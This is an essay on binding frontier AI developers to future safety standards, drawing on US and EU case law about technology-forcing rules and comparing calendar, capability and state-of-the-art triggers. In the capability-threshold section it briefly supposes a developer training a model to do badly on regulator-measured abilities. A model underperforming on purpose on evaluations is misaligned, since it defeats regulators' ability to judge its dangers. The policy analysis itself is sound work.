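# Binding frontier AI developers to future safety standards that depend on techniques not yet demonstrated

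## What it means to set a safety standard for the future

Most safety rules require firms to do things that somebody already knows how to do. A few, which economists and lawyers call technology-forcing rules, mandate a standard that existing technology cannot meet (Gerard and Lave, 2007, *Experiments in technology forcing*) and give industry until a later date to find a way to meet it. The best-known case is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which set emission limits for several industries before any technology existed to meet them (Equitable Growth, 2016). American courts have since had to decide how far such rules may go. Governments could take the same approach to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the firms that develop them. A government would require a level of safety that no developer can reach today, betting that researchers will find the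 necessary techniques by the deadline.

Suppose a legislature passes a law in January 2027 that sets a limit on how often a frontier model may take a seriously harmful action in testing. The limit is 1 in 1,000 test tasks from January 2028 and halves every year. These numbers are arbitrary. In year *t* the limit is (1/1,000) × (1/2)^(*t* − 2028), which gives 1 in 2,000 for 2029, 1 in 16,000 for 2032 and slightly less than one in a million for 2038.

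### The parts of the rule

The rule has to define which developers it covers. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which models those will be, so they suggest starting with models trained with a very large amount of computing power. They concede that their definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a definition based on risk would also in time cover models far behind the state of the art. This hardly matters for a rule that lasts a year, but under the invented rule, a start-up in 2032 could have to meet 1 in 16,000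 for a model that would have led the world in 2028. One way to avoid this problem is to cover large AI developers as firms, whatever models they build, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend for frontier AI statutes generally in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

The measure in a standard can be loosely or tightly specified. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, a summary of a workshop of officials and scholars, illustrate the difference with an example from the railways. A loose standard requires a railroad to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. The invented rule mixes the two. "At most 1 in 1,000" is tight, but "seriously harmful" is about as loose as "fire hazard", and much of the dispute would be over what that phrase means and who writes the test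 tasks. Low failure rates also take many tests to verify. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tasks without a single failure. The 2032 limit would require about 48,000.

The 1 in 1,000 is the safety threshold, the measured level of safety that a developer must reach before it may train, use or release a model. The rule's stringency, or how demanding that threshold is, doubles each year. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do rather than how safely it behaves. For example, stricter duties might begin once a model enables a non-expert to make a biological weapon, which Anderljung and colleagues list among the dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold must follow more rules but has not broken any, whereas a developer that misses a safety threshold may not go ahead.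 Usage varies, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic model of two racing firms, "safety threshold" means the level of capability beyond which development risks disaster.

The trigger is whatever brings a stricter duty into force. The invented rule uses the calendar, so the limit tightens each January whether or not the models have changed. The trigger could instead be a capability threshold, or an advance in the state of the art if the law required every developer to match the best method that any of them had shown to work. The lead time is the interval between adoption and compliance, here one year for the 2028 limit and five for the 2032 limit. The rule has no relief provision, such as a waiver, an extension or a fee, for a developer that tries to comply and fails. A careful drafter would add one, because without it a developer that cannot comply has to stop.

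### Results and methods

The hypothetical rule is a performance standard because it requires a result and leaves the method open. A design standard prescribes the method, for instance by requiring every frontier model to run under a second model that reviews each action before it takes effect. Coglianese and Nash treat the two as ends of a spectrum, and many rules fall between them. US railroad regulators, for example, require passenger cars to have a crash-absorbing design and also specify how much of an impact the cars must absorb in crash tests.

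No one can write a design standard for a technique that nobody has found, so a rule that depends on one has to specify only the result. But performance standards work best where regulators can measure performance directly, as with a monitor in a smokestack. Rare catastrophes have to be predicted from simulations and other models, and one workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models in their favour. Counting failures in tests, as the invented rule does, gives the regulator something to observe, but the regulator still has to predict from those failures how the AI model will behave in use. The workshop's organisers also found no systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds, so in 2003, at least, the common preference for performance standards rested on argument rather than systematic evidence.

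### Known and unknown techniques

A technique is demonstrated if somebody has already shown that it works at the required level under realistic conditions. It is projected if a rule assumes that it will work by the deadline although nobody has yet shown that it does. The same method can be either, depending on how strict the limit is. Suppose that the best existing methods hold a model to 1 failure in 1,500 tasks. Under the same rule, the 2028 limit then rests on demonstrated techniques and the 2029 limit on a projected one.

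Whether a standard demands more than current technology can deliver depends largely on how its limit is chosen. Coglianese and Nash describe two bases for a limit, a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and a finding about what known technologies can achieve. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses the second for industrial wastewater. It picks a model technology, works out what that technology achieves, and sets the result as a limit that plants may meet by any method. This produces a performance standard that known technology can already meet. A limit based on acceptable risk isn't tied to existing technology, so it can be much stricter than anything firms know how to meet.

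People often confuse two features of such rules, the tightening schedule and the dependence on an unknown technique. A rule can tighten on a schedule using only known techniques. If some expensive method already held models to 1 failure in 20,000, the invented rule would require no new technique until 2033, and its schedule would only give firms time to buy and install the existing one. A rule can also depend on an unknown technique without having a schedule. An example would be a law that forbids the release of any frontier model until its developer proves that the model will never deceive its operators, which nobody knows how to do. The invented rule has both features once its limit is stricter than anyone can meet, so a record of firms meeting phased deadlines with existing equipment does not show that the techniques it needs will be discovered on time.

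### Why bind the future

The case begins with the claim that firms left to themselves do too little safety research. A laboratory that finds a way to stop models from taking harmful actions bears the whole cost of the search. Rivals can then copy the method, and the people it protects pay nothing for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists these spillovers and the large fixed costs of starting such research among the reasons the frontier AI industry does too little of it. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for an insurance mandate, but the point about spillovers does not depend on that.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many harms from AI fall on third parties and are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, which weakens the incentive further. This reasoning leads people to describe safety as a public good. *Examining AI Safety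 as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) discusses the uses and limits of that framing.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one version of the mechanism. A provider licenses its AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a booking chatbot, and the agencies bear the loss when the chatbot gives bad legal advice. An agency's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect training and β measures how easily the model learns. Each extra batch of data lowers the cost by less than the one before. The provider's data benefit every agency, but the provider recovers only part of the gain through the access fees it negotiates with each one, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole.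 The agencies, competing with one another, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

That is decent support for having a minimum standard, but weaker support for a technology-forcing rule, since Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more data always improves safety. A developer whose limit depends on a projected technique can't rely on more data, because it could spend its whole budget on known methods and still miss the limit.

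Competition between developers makes matters worse. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, who model firms racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides its spending between speed and safety, and as more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share into speed. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the outcome to be bad on balance, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they raced or not. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too, and rules that bind every firm can relieve the same pressure. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that appropriate standards on both the makers of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it work as a commitment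 device and improve both safety and performance, while weak standards on the specialists alone can reduce safety. Tsoy, using a different model of costs, finds no such backfiring. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism. It is familiar in theory, but these papers reason from assumed incentives, not from the laboratories' accounts.

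A rule confined to today's techniques would satisfy the argument so far, but it would give developers no reason to improve on those techniques. Once a developer has met the limit, a better method brings it no legal benefit, and the developer may prefer to keep the method quiet in case the regulator makes it the new norm. If the limit will fall next January, the same method gives the developer a year of lawful sales.

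Some evidence suggests that firms respond in this way. *Forcing Technological Change*, which draws on patents, technical papers and interviews with experts, concludes that high standards were an important driver of innovation in car emissions control. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a literature review from a Washington think tank, lists twelve conditions that make an innovative response more likely. These include that the industry expects regulation to grow stricter, that the threat of enforcement is credible and that the regulation uses performance standards. The review cites the scrubbers that clean power-plant smoke, which turned out to be relatively cheap after the industry had predicted bankruptcy. It also warns that no condition or combination of conditions guarantees innovation.

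### Nobody knows how to schedule a discovery

The main objection is that the halving in the hypothetical rule is just arithmetic, and there is no guarantee that research will produce a method by 2031. A legislature can set a sensible date for installing equipment by looking at how long installation took elsewhere, but no such record exists for a technique that nobody has found.

Experience with cars illustrates the difficulty but does not quite prove the objection. Gerard and Lave compare the US government's 1969 airbag mandate with its 1970 requirement for much cleaner exhaust by 1975. The exhaust requirement forced carmakers to adopt catalytic converters, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly twenty years. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and to how regulators carried out the two policies, not to the complexity or cost of the technologies, so the airbag delay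 is poor evidence that invention cannot be made to meet a deadline. California's 1990 zero-emission vehicle rule is better evidence for the objection. According to ITIF, the state had to scale it back when carmakers could not produce complying cars at a reasonable cost.

Regulators are also badly placed to predict whether a limit of 1 in 16,000 can be met by 2032, because the people best able to tell work for the firms it would bind. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) says that a small number of private, self-interested actors hold most of the knowledge about AI risks, and that turning phrases such as "dangerous capabilities" into working definitions is sometimes not technically feasible.

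A wrong guess could make the limit too lax to force any change, or so strict that it keeps useful models off the market. *Radical Optionality* describes how calls to pre-empt speculative AI risks can resemble the overregulation of nuclear power, which arguably deprived the world of cheap clean energy. Firms working to a deadline also don't always direct their effort where the legislature hoped. Some of the experts ITIF reviews hold that regulated firms retreat to well-established methods to minimise uncertainty, and that spending on compliance crowds out more valuable research. ITIF (2011) had earlier cautioned that a requirement to innovate can yield "dud" products. Under the invented rule, a dud would be a method that reduces test failures without making the model any less dangerous.

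How much these considerations matter depends on what kind of problem AI safety is. A deadline can speed up a solution if progress comes steadily from money and engineering effort, but it can only add to the number of people looking for one if the solution requires an idea that nobody has had.

There are three broad positions. The first is to write the demanding limit and its date into law now, so that firms have to search for a way to meet it. The second is to require only what demonstrated techniques can achieve, and tighten the law when better ones appear. The third is to use public money to develop new techniques before any law requires them.

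## Whether the law allows a rule to rest on an unproven technique

In the United States, whether a rule can rest on an unproven technique depends mostly on who sets the limit. A legislature can write a future limit into a statute without showing that anyone will be able to meet it. If it leaves the limit to an agency, the agency has to explain why it expects the technology to be ready in time, and a court can strike down the rule if the explanation is poor.

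The Clean Air Act contains limits of both kinds. Congress limited hydrocarbons from cars to 1.5 grams per mile for models built from 1977 to 1979, and required later models to emit at least 90 per cent less than the 1970 standards allowed. A carmaker could not escape the hydrocarbon limit by proving that no technology would meet it. Congress also set limits for carbon monoxide and oxides of nitrogen, but allowed waivers for certain manufacturers that lacked the technology. It left limits for other pollutants to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must first find them technically feasible.

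American courts ask very little of Congress here. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an economic law may rest on rational speculation without any evidence behind it. The invented rule, a statute whose limit halves every year, would therefore probably survive the complaint that nobody knows how to meet its 2032 figure. (A law that stopped developers from publishing a model might also face a free-speech challenge, and there courts can demand much more.)

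Congress has sometimes been more cautious than the courts require. In 1970 it set no limit on particulates, or soot, in vehicle exhaust because, as a Senate committee explained, nobody would be able to measure them until 1972. The committee expected regulators to act once a method existed. By 1977 EPA had proposed only a smoke standard for heavy diesels, and an impatient Congress ordered it to regulate soot from heavy vehicles. EPA took the order to cover diesel cars as well. Its limits for diesel cars led to the best-known ruling on unproven technology, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981) (*NRDC v. EPA*). The ruling came from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national regulations.

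### The diesel case

In February 1979 EPA proposed to limit soot from diesel cars to 0.60 grams per mile from model year 1981 and to 0.20 from 1983. The diesels then on sale emitted between 0.23 grams (the Volkswagen Rabbit) and 0.84 (the Oldsmobile 350). The final rule, issued in 1980, delayed the limits to 1982 and 1985. EPA thought the technology for the 0.20 limit would probably be ready for 1984 models and added a year as a margin for error. The carmakers accepted the first limit but challenged the second in court. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, also sued because it thought the rule was too weak.

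The 0.20 limit depended on the trap-oxidizer, a device that filters soot out of the exhaust and periodically burns it off. A plain filter would clog, and EPA doubted that car owners would clean or replace it. Burning the soot continuously would require keeping the exhaust at about 1,000°F. The trap-oxidizer would avoid both problems if someone could find a filter material that withstood repeated burning.

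The best run anyone had reported to EPA was 12,800 miles, with a metal mesh soot trap in an Opel that General Motors (GM) was testing. At the end the trap still caught about 55 per cent of the soot, much as it had when new, but the driver had avoided hills, hard acceleration and speeds above 45 miles per hour. The law defined the useful life of a car as 50,000 miles, and EPA had written in its own analysis that a trap should last 100,000. GM argued that no one could say when a working system would exist until researchers knew more, so any limit that relied on one was premature, whatever its date.

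The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit by two votes to one. Judge Mikva wrote for the majority that if judges demanded the certainty that is reasonable for existing equipment, EPA could never set a limit until the necessary technology was already available. Congress had told the agency to press for better technology than existed. But an earlier ruling had forbidden "crystal ball" inquiry, so the agency could not simply announce that the device would appear. The court placed the agency's forecast somewhere between health risks at the edge of scientific knowledge, where an agency may act on suspicion and incomplete data, and facts that engineers can readily check, where a court examines the agency's methods closely.

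The majority then set a three-part test. The agency must answer any theoretical objections to the technique, identify the major steps that remain in developing it, and give plausible reasons for believing that industry can complete each step in the time available. It need not solve every engineering problem in advance or rebut speculation that something unforeseen might go wrong.

EPA easily satisfied the first two parts. GM had called trap-oxidizers the most promising kind of particulate trap, and it agreed with EPA that the remaining steps were to find a durable and efficient filter, choose a way of igniting the soot and control the burning automatically. Ignition looked manageable because restricting the engine's air supply heats the exhaust, and GM had achieved good results with this method alone at speeds above 35 miles per hour. In an EPA test of the same method, temperatures above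 1,100°F blew a hole in the trap, but the court did not accept that one accident proved the process uncontrollable. GM's prototype already used a microprocessor for automatic control.

Durability was harder to show. EPA pointed out that many materials worked well at first and that several of these were hybrids, so a new combination of known materials might be enough. Progress had been quick over the previous eighteen months. Few long tests existed because researchers hadn't wanted to pay for them before settling more basic questions. The manufacturers themselves had named 1985 as a possible date. The majority's legal standard required only plausible reasons, and it found that these were plausible.

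The manufacturers' forecasts probably mattered more than the court admitted. GM had told EPA that its programme indicated a possibility of production in model year 1985, and the majority took this as a sign that the two sides disagreed about when the device would work, not whether it ever would. A firm that expects to be regulated therefore has a reason not to disclose optimistic forecasts. An AI developer that announces when it expects to solve a safety problem gives a regulator similar evidence.

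Judge Robb accepted the majority's test but dissented because he thought EPA had failed it. GM had been working on the problem since 1974 and had tried materials from at least 16 manufacturers, and the best of them had lasted about a quarter of the required distance. EPA's staff had written that durability needed more basic research, but the published rule described the remaining work as engineering that depended mainly on resources. "Pious hope and speculation cannot take the place of evidence," Robb wrote. The three judges split while applying the same test to the same facts, which shows how much judges can differ over what is "plausible."

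### Why the lead time helped

EPA allowed two to two and a half years to finish the design and about the same again to prepare for production. A long lead time makes any forecast less certain, but it also gives engineers longer to turn a sound idea into a working device. More important, it gives EPA time to change the rule. If work on the trap-oxidizer fell behind, EPA could loosen the limit before any manufacturer had committed to mass production, and the mistake would have cost fairly little.

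A rule that relies on an unproven technique is easier to correct if the technique works somewhat worse than forecast than if it stops working. If traps lasted but caught only 55 per cent of the soot, most diesels would still comply and EPA could accommodate the rest with a small change. A car that just met the 1982 limit of 0.60 grams would emit about 0.5 grams after the 15 to 20 per cent reduction that EPA expected from changes to engines and vehicle size, and a 55 per cent trap would cut that to 0.22 or 0.23. If traps kept falling apart, however, EPA would have to rewrite the limit for all but the smallest diesels.

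The court accepted EPA's forecast partly because EPA could later revise the standard. That is a problem for anyone who wants to bind an industry to a future standard. A rule that the agency could not revise would put more pressure on firms to find a solution, but a court would want much better evidence that one was coming.

The court rejected NRDC's complaints as well as GM's. NRDC wanted the 0.20 limit to take effect a year earlier, but the court replied that even 1985 was uncertain. NRDC also wanted EPA to keep tightening the limit until controlling a diesel's emissions cost more than controlling a petrol car's. The court answered that scientific progress does not follow research spending predictably enough for an agency to calculate how much cleaner a given sum would make the exhaust. Finally, NRDC objected that EPA had chosen a limit that even the dirtiest diesel could be expected to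 meet. The court held that this choice was within the agency's discretion, but noted that it had accepted in an earlier decision that a standard might drive some models off the market, so long as the public could still buy enough cars. An agency regulating frontier AI would also have to choose between a threshold that every developer can be expected to reach and one that only the best can.

### What became of the limit and the device

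EPA postponed the 0.20 limit early in 1984, and it took effect in model year 1987 instead of 1985. Mercedes-Benz still fitted trap-oxidizers to diesel cars it sold in California from model year 1985, so the device reached the road in the year EPA had predicted. But traps clogged in use, and Mercedes later replaced them free of charge. By then Americans had largely stopped buying diesel cars, so the limit was never much of a test of the whole industry. Filters that clean themselves by burning soot reached mass production in 2000, when Peugeot put one on a large saloon.

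The majority had called the pace of development the essential question in the case, and EPA got the pace wrong. Its engineers had the right idea about the device and about when someone would first sell one, but durability, the point on which Judge Robb dissented, remained unsolved for years. The ruling was not a bad one, because the court had asked whether the forecast was reasonable in 1980 and had counted on EPA to move the date if the forecast failed, as EPA then did. But it shows that a rule can pass the legal test even when the technique it depends on will not be ready in time.

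### The firm that prepared

Eight years before the diesel case, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, refused to trust an EPA forecast in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). Congress had set exhaust limits for 1975 models in a statute that let EPA suspend them for one year. Carmakers asked for the suspension, EPA refused in May 1972, and the court overturned the refusal in February 1973. According to ELR's case summary, the court did not order the suspension itself. It sent the question back to EPA, which granted the extra year that April.

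In that case EPA had relied on test results rather than predicting an invention. The results all showed cars failing the limits, but EPA claimed that with suitable adjustments they showed that cars would pass. The D.C. Circuit later described the weaknesses of those adjustments when it compared the two cases. EPA had emissions data from cars at 4,000 miles and had to estimate their emissions over the next 46,000. In one instance its correction for wear assumed that the controls would improve with age, although the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that performance would deteriorate by a factor of 2.5. EPA also lacked adequate data from GM, so it assumed that Ford's devices would work equally well in GM's cars.

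The judges looked so closely at these methods because of the consequences of an error. The academy had found that a year's delay would do little environmental harm, but refusing the delay could do considerable harm if the industry then failed to meet the limits. EPA would have to relax them at the last minute, after production had begun, which would hurt Ford, the firm that had taken the law most seriously. Ford was technologically ahead and would already be building cars that ran cleaner but drove worse, while its rivals would be free to sell cars that drove better. The court also thought strict limits might be counterproductive, since drivers who disliked the new cars would keep their old, much dirtier ones.

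In the diesel case, production was still years away, so if the limit proved too strict, regulators could loosen it without punishing anyone. Together, the two rulings suggest that a rule should require decisions on relief well before firms have to commit themselves. A car company commits itself when it orders tooling. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be starting a large training run built around a particular safety method. But software is easier to change late than an assembly line, so relief may remain harmless for longer.

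International Harvester also suggests that a legislature cannot always avoid the whole problem by fixing the limit itself. Congress had fixed the limit for 1975, and no court questioned its power to do so. But it had also added a relief provision that required an agency to decide whether the technology was ready, and that decision was open to challenge like any other. The invented rule would lead to the same kind of challenge if its drafter added a waiver for developers that try and fail.

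### "Will be available" and "adequately demonstrated"

The diesel rule was lawful partly because of the wording of the statute. Section 202 of the Clean Air Act, which covers vehicles, delays each standard until industry has had time for "the development and application of the requisite technology". For some vehicles, it bases the standard on technology that "will be available" in a given model year. Section 111, which covers power plants and factories, instead requires a standard to reflect the best system of emission reduction that EPA determines "has been adequately demonstrated", taking cost and other factors into account.

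The past tense matters less than one might expect. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a section 111 case, the D.C. Circuit held that whether a technology counts as available depends partly on lead time, and it allowed EPA to consider what it could fairly project for the plants it was regulating. So the phrase does not require most plants to be using the system already, but it does require something to have worked somewhere, on a scale that makes the projection believable. A standard based on the trap-oxidizer, whose best run covered a quarter of the distance, would have been much harder to defend under section 111.

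EPA has recently given opposite answers on whether one technology, carbon capture and storage, is "adequately demonstrated". In April 2024 it issued limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. For coal plants that would run for many more years, and for new gas plants that run most of the time, EPA based the limits on equipment that captures 90 per cent of the carbon dioxide and stores it underground. Plants had until 1 January 2032 to comply, nearly eight years. According to a summary by Harvard EELP (2024), an energy law programme, the rule set an emission rate for each category of plant and let owners meet it with any technology or fuel. EPA found at the time that 90 per cent capture was adequately demonstrated, that its cost was reasonable and that plants could meet the limits on time.

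On 14 September 2026 EPA, under a new administration, signed a repeal of most of the rule. EPA (2026) said in its fact sheet that the requirements depended on technology that is not available at the necessary scale and pace, and that they imposed unreasonable costs and unrealistic timelines. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026), EPA formally found that nobody has adequately demonstrated 90 per cent capture, that the cost is unreasonable and that plants could not reach the limit by January 2032. EPA also rejected a separate requirement that some coal plants burn 40 per cent natural gas by 2030, partly because it doubted that companies could build the pipelines by then.

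CATF (the Clean Air Task Force, another environmental group) and NRDC (2025) had answered these arguments when EPA proposed the repeal. They argued that the 2024 findings rested on a strong and detailed technical record, and that the new conclusions were arbitrary because they were unfounded and contradicted EPA's earlier findings. The point about contradiction has some legal weight. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy but must give a more detailed explanation when the new policy contradicts its own earlier findings of fact.

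Environmental and health groups challenged the repeal in *American Lung Association v. EPA* on 17 September, within hours of its publication. Twenty-one states and several cities followed on 1 October. They argue that EPA abandoned the limits without properly considering reasonable alternatives or the health and climate costs, according to Boston 25 News' *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*. The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November 2026, and the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on the merits by 3 November, according to Jones (2026), in *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*.

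Whoever wins, a rule that depends on an agency's forecast is vulnerable to the agency changing that forecast. The deference that protected EPA's optimism about trap-oxidizers could equally protect its pessimism about carbon capture. A utility that had started planning for 2032 would have been preparing for a requirement that lasted less than two and a half years. Whether equipment counts as proven also depends on the level of the limit. EPA has left in force, at least for now, a 2015 standard that assumes new coal plants capture only part of their carbon dioxide, so it currently treats the same equipment as good enough for that limit but unproven for another.

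### An AI statute that is silent on the question

Congress might well tell an agency to set "appropriate" safety standards for frontier AI without specifying whether those standards may depend on undemonstrated techniques. Until 2024, the agency could have filled that gap. Under Chevron deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts accepted any reasonable interpretation an agency gave to an ambiguous statute it administered. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that deference. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though the agency's view can inform their decision.

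The judges in the 1981 diesel case had to interpret the Clean Air Act and assess a forecast. *Loper Bright* changes how courts do the first but has little effect on the second. EPA had waived the nitrogen oxide limit for some diesels because the usual way of reducing those gases produces more soot. The Act allowed a waiver only for technology with a potential "long-term air quality benefit", which EPA took to mean that the engines would probably meet whatever standards applied when the waiver ended. NRDC complained that this was circular, since EPA had set the soot limit at a level that every diesel could meet if it had a waiver. The D.C. Circuit conceded that there was something paradoxical about this, but accepted EPA's interpretation because it was plausible, which would not be enough after *Loper Bright*.

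Courts treat the forecast itself differently. The National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that agencies still receive fairly deferential review of certain factual findings and of the choices Congress has left to them. EPA appears to have built its repeal around this distinction. It based the final rule mainly on technical findings about carbon capture. A separate proposal contains its broader legal theory that section 111 gives it no power to regulate power plants for the sake of the global climate. If a court endorsed that theory, no later administration could reverse it simply by reading the statute differently.

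If an AI agency's statute did not say whether rules may rely on projected techniques, the agency would face two separate disputes. Judges would first decide, without deferring to the agency, whether Congress had allowed such rules at all. If they decided that it had, the agency would still have to defend its forecast, probably under something like the three-part test. It might be unable even to list the steps remaining to develop a method that reliably stops models from deceiving their operators. Losing the first dispute would be worse, because the agency could repair a weak forecast with better evidence, but only Congress, or a court willing to overrule itself, could restore a power that the courts had found missing.

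The major questions doctrine makes the first dispute harder to win. Under it, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they let an agency exercise a power of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). According to Mondaq's *Power Plants See Fewer Emissions Regulations As EPA Repeals Greenhouse Gas Limits*, the Court decided that Congress had not given EPA the authority to devise emission caps that relied on moving electricity generation from fossil fuels to cleaner sources.

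An emissions limit that is impossible to meet can have the same effect as an order to switch fuels. EPA now argues that the 2032 capture requirement was impracticable and would in effect have forced plants to close, and that it therefore amounted to the kind of shift that *West Virginia* forbids. No court has yet ruled on this argument. If it succeeded, a developer could make the same argument about AI. A safety threshold that nobody can reach is in practice a ban on new frontier models, and a court might well doubt that Congress authorized an agency to impose one by telling it to set "appropriate" standards. This argument gets easier to make the more a rule depends on an unproven technique.

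Agencies can also invoke the doctrine against their own authority. EPA (2026) did so in a February 2026 rule on vehicles, and concluded that section 202(a)(1) did not authorize it to regulate greenhouse gases in response to global climate change. The court had upheld the diesel limit under the same provision, though EPA's conclusion does not extend to soot, which is a local pollutant. A regulator that no longer wants a technology-forcing rule can thus repeal it by denying that it ever had the power to adopt it.

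Congress could prevent much of this with careful drafting. An AI statute could let the agency set thresholds that it determines developers will be able to meet by the compliance date, including with techniques that nobody has yet demonstrated. It could also state that a developer that misses a threshold may not release its model, so that no one could later claim Congress had overlooked that possibility. Or Congress could write the thresholds into the statute itself, leaving no forecast for a court to review. The wording matters a good deal. The D.C. Circuit later took a stricter view of EPA's forecasts of biofuel supply under a differently worded provision of the same Act.

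### Review in the European Union

European Union (EU) law distinguishes less sharply between legislatures and agencies, because the Court of Justice can strike down legislation as well as regulations. One ground is proportionality, which requires a measure to suit a legitimate aim and go no further than the aim requires. Where several measures would work, the legislature should choose the least burdensome, and the burden must not be out of proportion to the benefit. In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the court applied this test to a limit that tightened in steps on set dates.

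The case concerned MMT, a manganese compound that some refiners add to petrol to raise its octane rating. A 2009 directive limited it to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from January 2011 and to 2 milligrams from January 2014. The directive also required the European Commission to develop a method for testing the risks of metallic additives and to report by the end of 2012, and it provided for the limit to be revised in light of the results. Afton, which makes MMT, argued that the EU had restricted its product without adequate scientific evidence of harm.

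The court upheld the limits. It gives the legislature broad discretion in fields that require political, economic and social choices and complex assessments, and it will annul a measure as disproportionate only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate to its aim. Under the precautionary principle, the legislature may act before scientists have established whether a risk exists or how large it is, so long as a real likelihood of harm remains. The legislature must still show that it considered the relevant facts and used the best scientific data available. This duty is not very demanding in practice, but it is more than American courts require of Congress.

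*Afton* supports scheduling a stricter limit while the danger is still uncertain, but nobody in that case doubted that refiners could comply, since they could leave the additive out. A developer challenging an AI threshold might concede the danger and argue that a limit no one can meet goes further than necessary, because a duty to use the best demonstrated techniques would protect the public with less burden on developers. The EU would answer that those techniques do not give the level of protection it has chosen. The court's deference in *Afton* suggests that the EU would have the stronger argument, especially if the law, like the directive in that case, required a scientific review a year before the stricter limit took effect.

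## How a rising safety requirement is written

A legislature that sets a future limit has to decide what makes the limit tighten. The trigger can be a calendar date, a capability threshold or an advance in the state of the art. The choice determines what the regulator has to predict and what developers can plan for.

### Calendar dates

With a calendar trigger, the legislature sets every limit at the start. The limit in the invented rule, for example, reaches 1 in 8,000 in 2031. A developer can look up the limit for any year and work backwards to decide when to start research on a method it will need by then. Nobody has to decide in 2031 whether models have become dangerous enough to justify the stricter limit, so developers have no such decision to lobby or sue over.

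The EU regulates the energy use of many products this way under its Ecodesign Directive. *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS* (Siderius and Nakagami, 2012) describes the usual schedule, in which a modest limit takes effect about a year after the regulation is published and a stricter one two or three years later. From August 2010, for example, a television could draw up to 20 watts plus about 4.3 watts per square decimetre of screen, and from April 2012 the limit was 20 per cent lower.

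Before it sets such numbers, the EU studies the best products already on sale. No products yet use a projected technique, so the regulator has to forecast both what developers will achieve and how much safety the public will need. The schedule fails if AI develops faster or slower than the legislature expected. If models start doing dangerous work two years early, the limit in force will be one meant for weaker models. If progress stalls, developers keep paying for lower failure rates in models that have barely changed.

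### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold removes the need to guess when a danger will arrive. The law might require 1 in 8,000 from any model that can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon, whether the first such model appears in 2027 or 2035. Anthropic built its voluntary safety policy around similar triggers. But to set a threshold, the regulator has to know which abilities are dangerous, how much of each is too much, and how to test for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the dangerous properties of future models are still unclear and disputed, and that regulation should for now mainly help governments learn what they are.

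A developer under this trigger knows what it will have to do but not when. It can make a fair guess because it decides what to train, but models sometimes show abilities that nobody predicted, so it may learn only after training that a model has reached the threshold. If the required safety method takes three years to develop, the developer then has a finished model it cannot use. A second, lower threshold could reduce this problem by requiring developers to start work on the method while their models are still some way below the dangerous level.

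The trigger also gives firms a reason to stay just below it. In their CSET paper on defining frontier AI, Toner and Fist compare the trigger to the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into small ones. An AI developer might test for dangerous abilities less thoroughly than it could, or train a model to do badly on the abilities the regulator measures.

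### The state of the art: Japan's Top Runner programme

A regulator that uses the state of the art as its trigger finds the best product currently made and requires every other producer to match it by a later date. Japan has regulated the energy efficiency of products this way since 1999, and the IEA's *Top Runner Programme* calls the scheme the country's main measure for energy-consuming products. The scheme began with 11 types of product, including cars and air conditioners, and covered 31 by 2015.

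*Top Runner Program* (2015), an official guide, sets out the procedure. A working group first decides which products to include and how to measure them. With the industry's help, it then measures every model on the market and finds the most efficient one. It estimates how much further the technology will improve, adds that to the best model's performance, and sets the result as a target for a year between three and ten years away. In that year, each manufacturer's products must meet the target on average, weighted by the number of units it ships. For AI failure rates, the same procedure would give

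next limit = *b* × (1 − *g*),

where *b* is the lowest failure rate any developer has achieved and *g* is the improvement the regulator expects by the deadline. If the best developer has reached 1 in 2,000 and the regulator expects failures to fall by half, everyone must reach 1 in 4,000.

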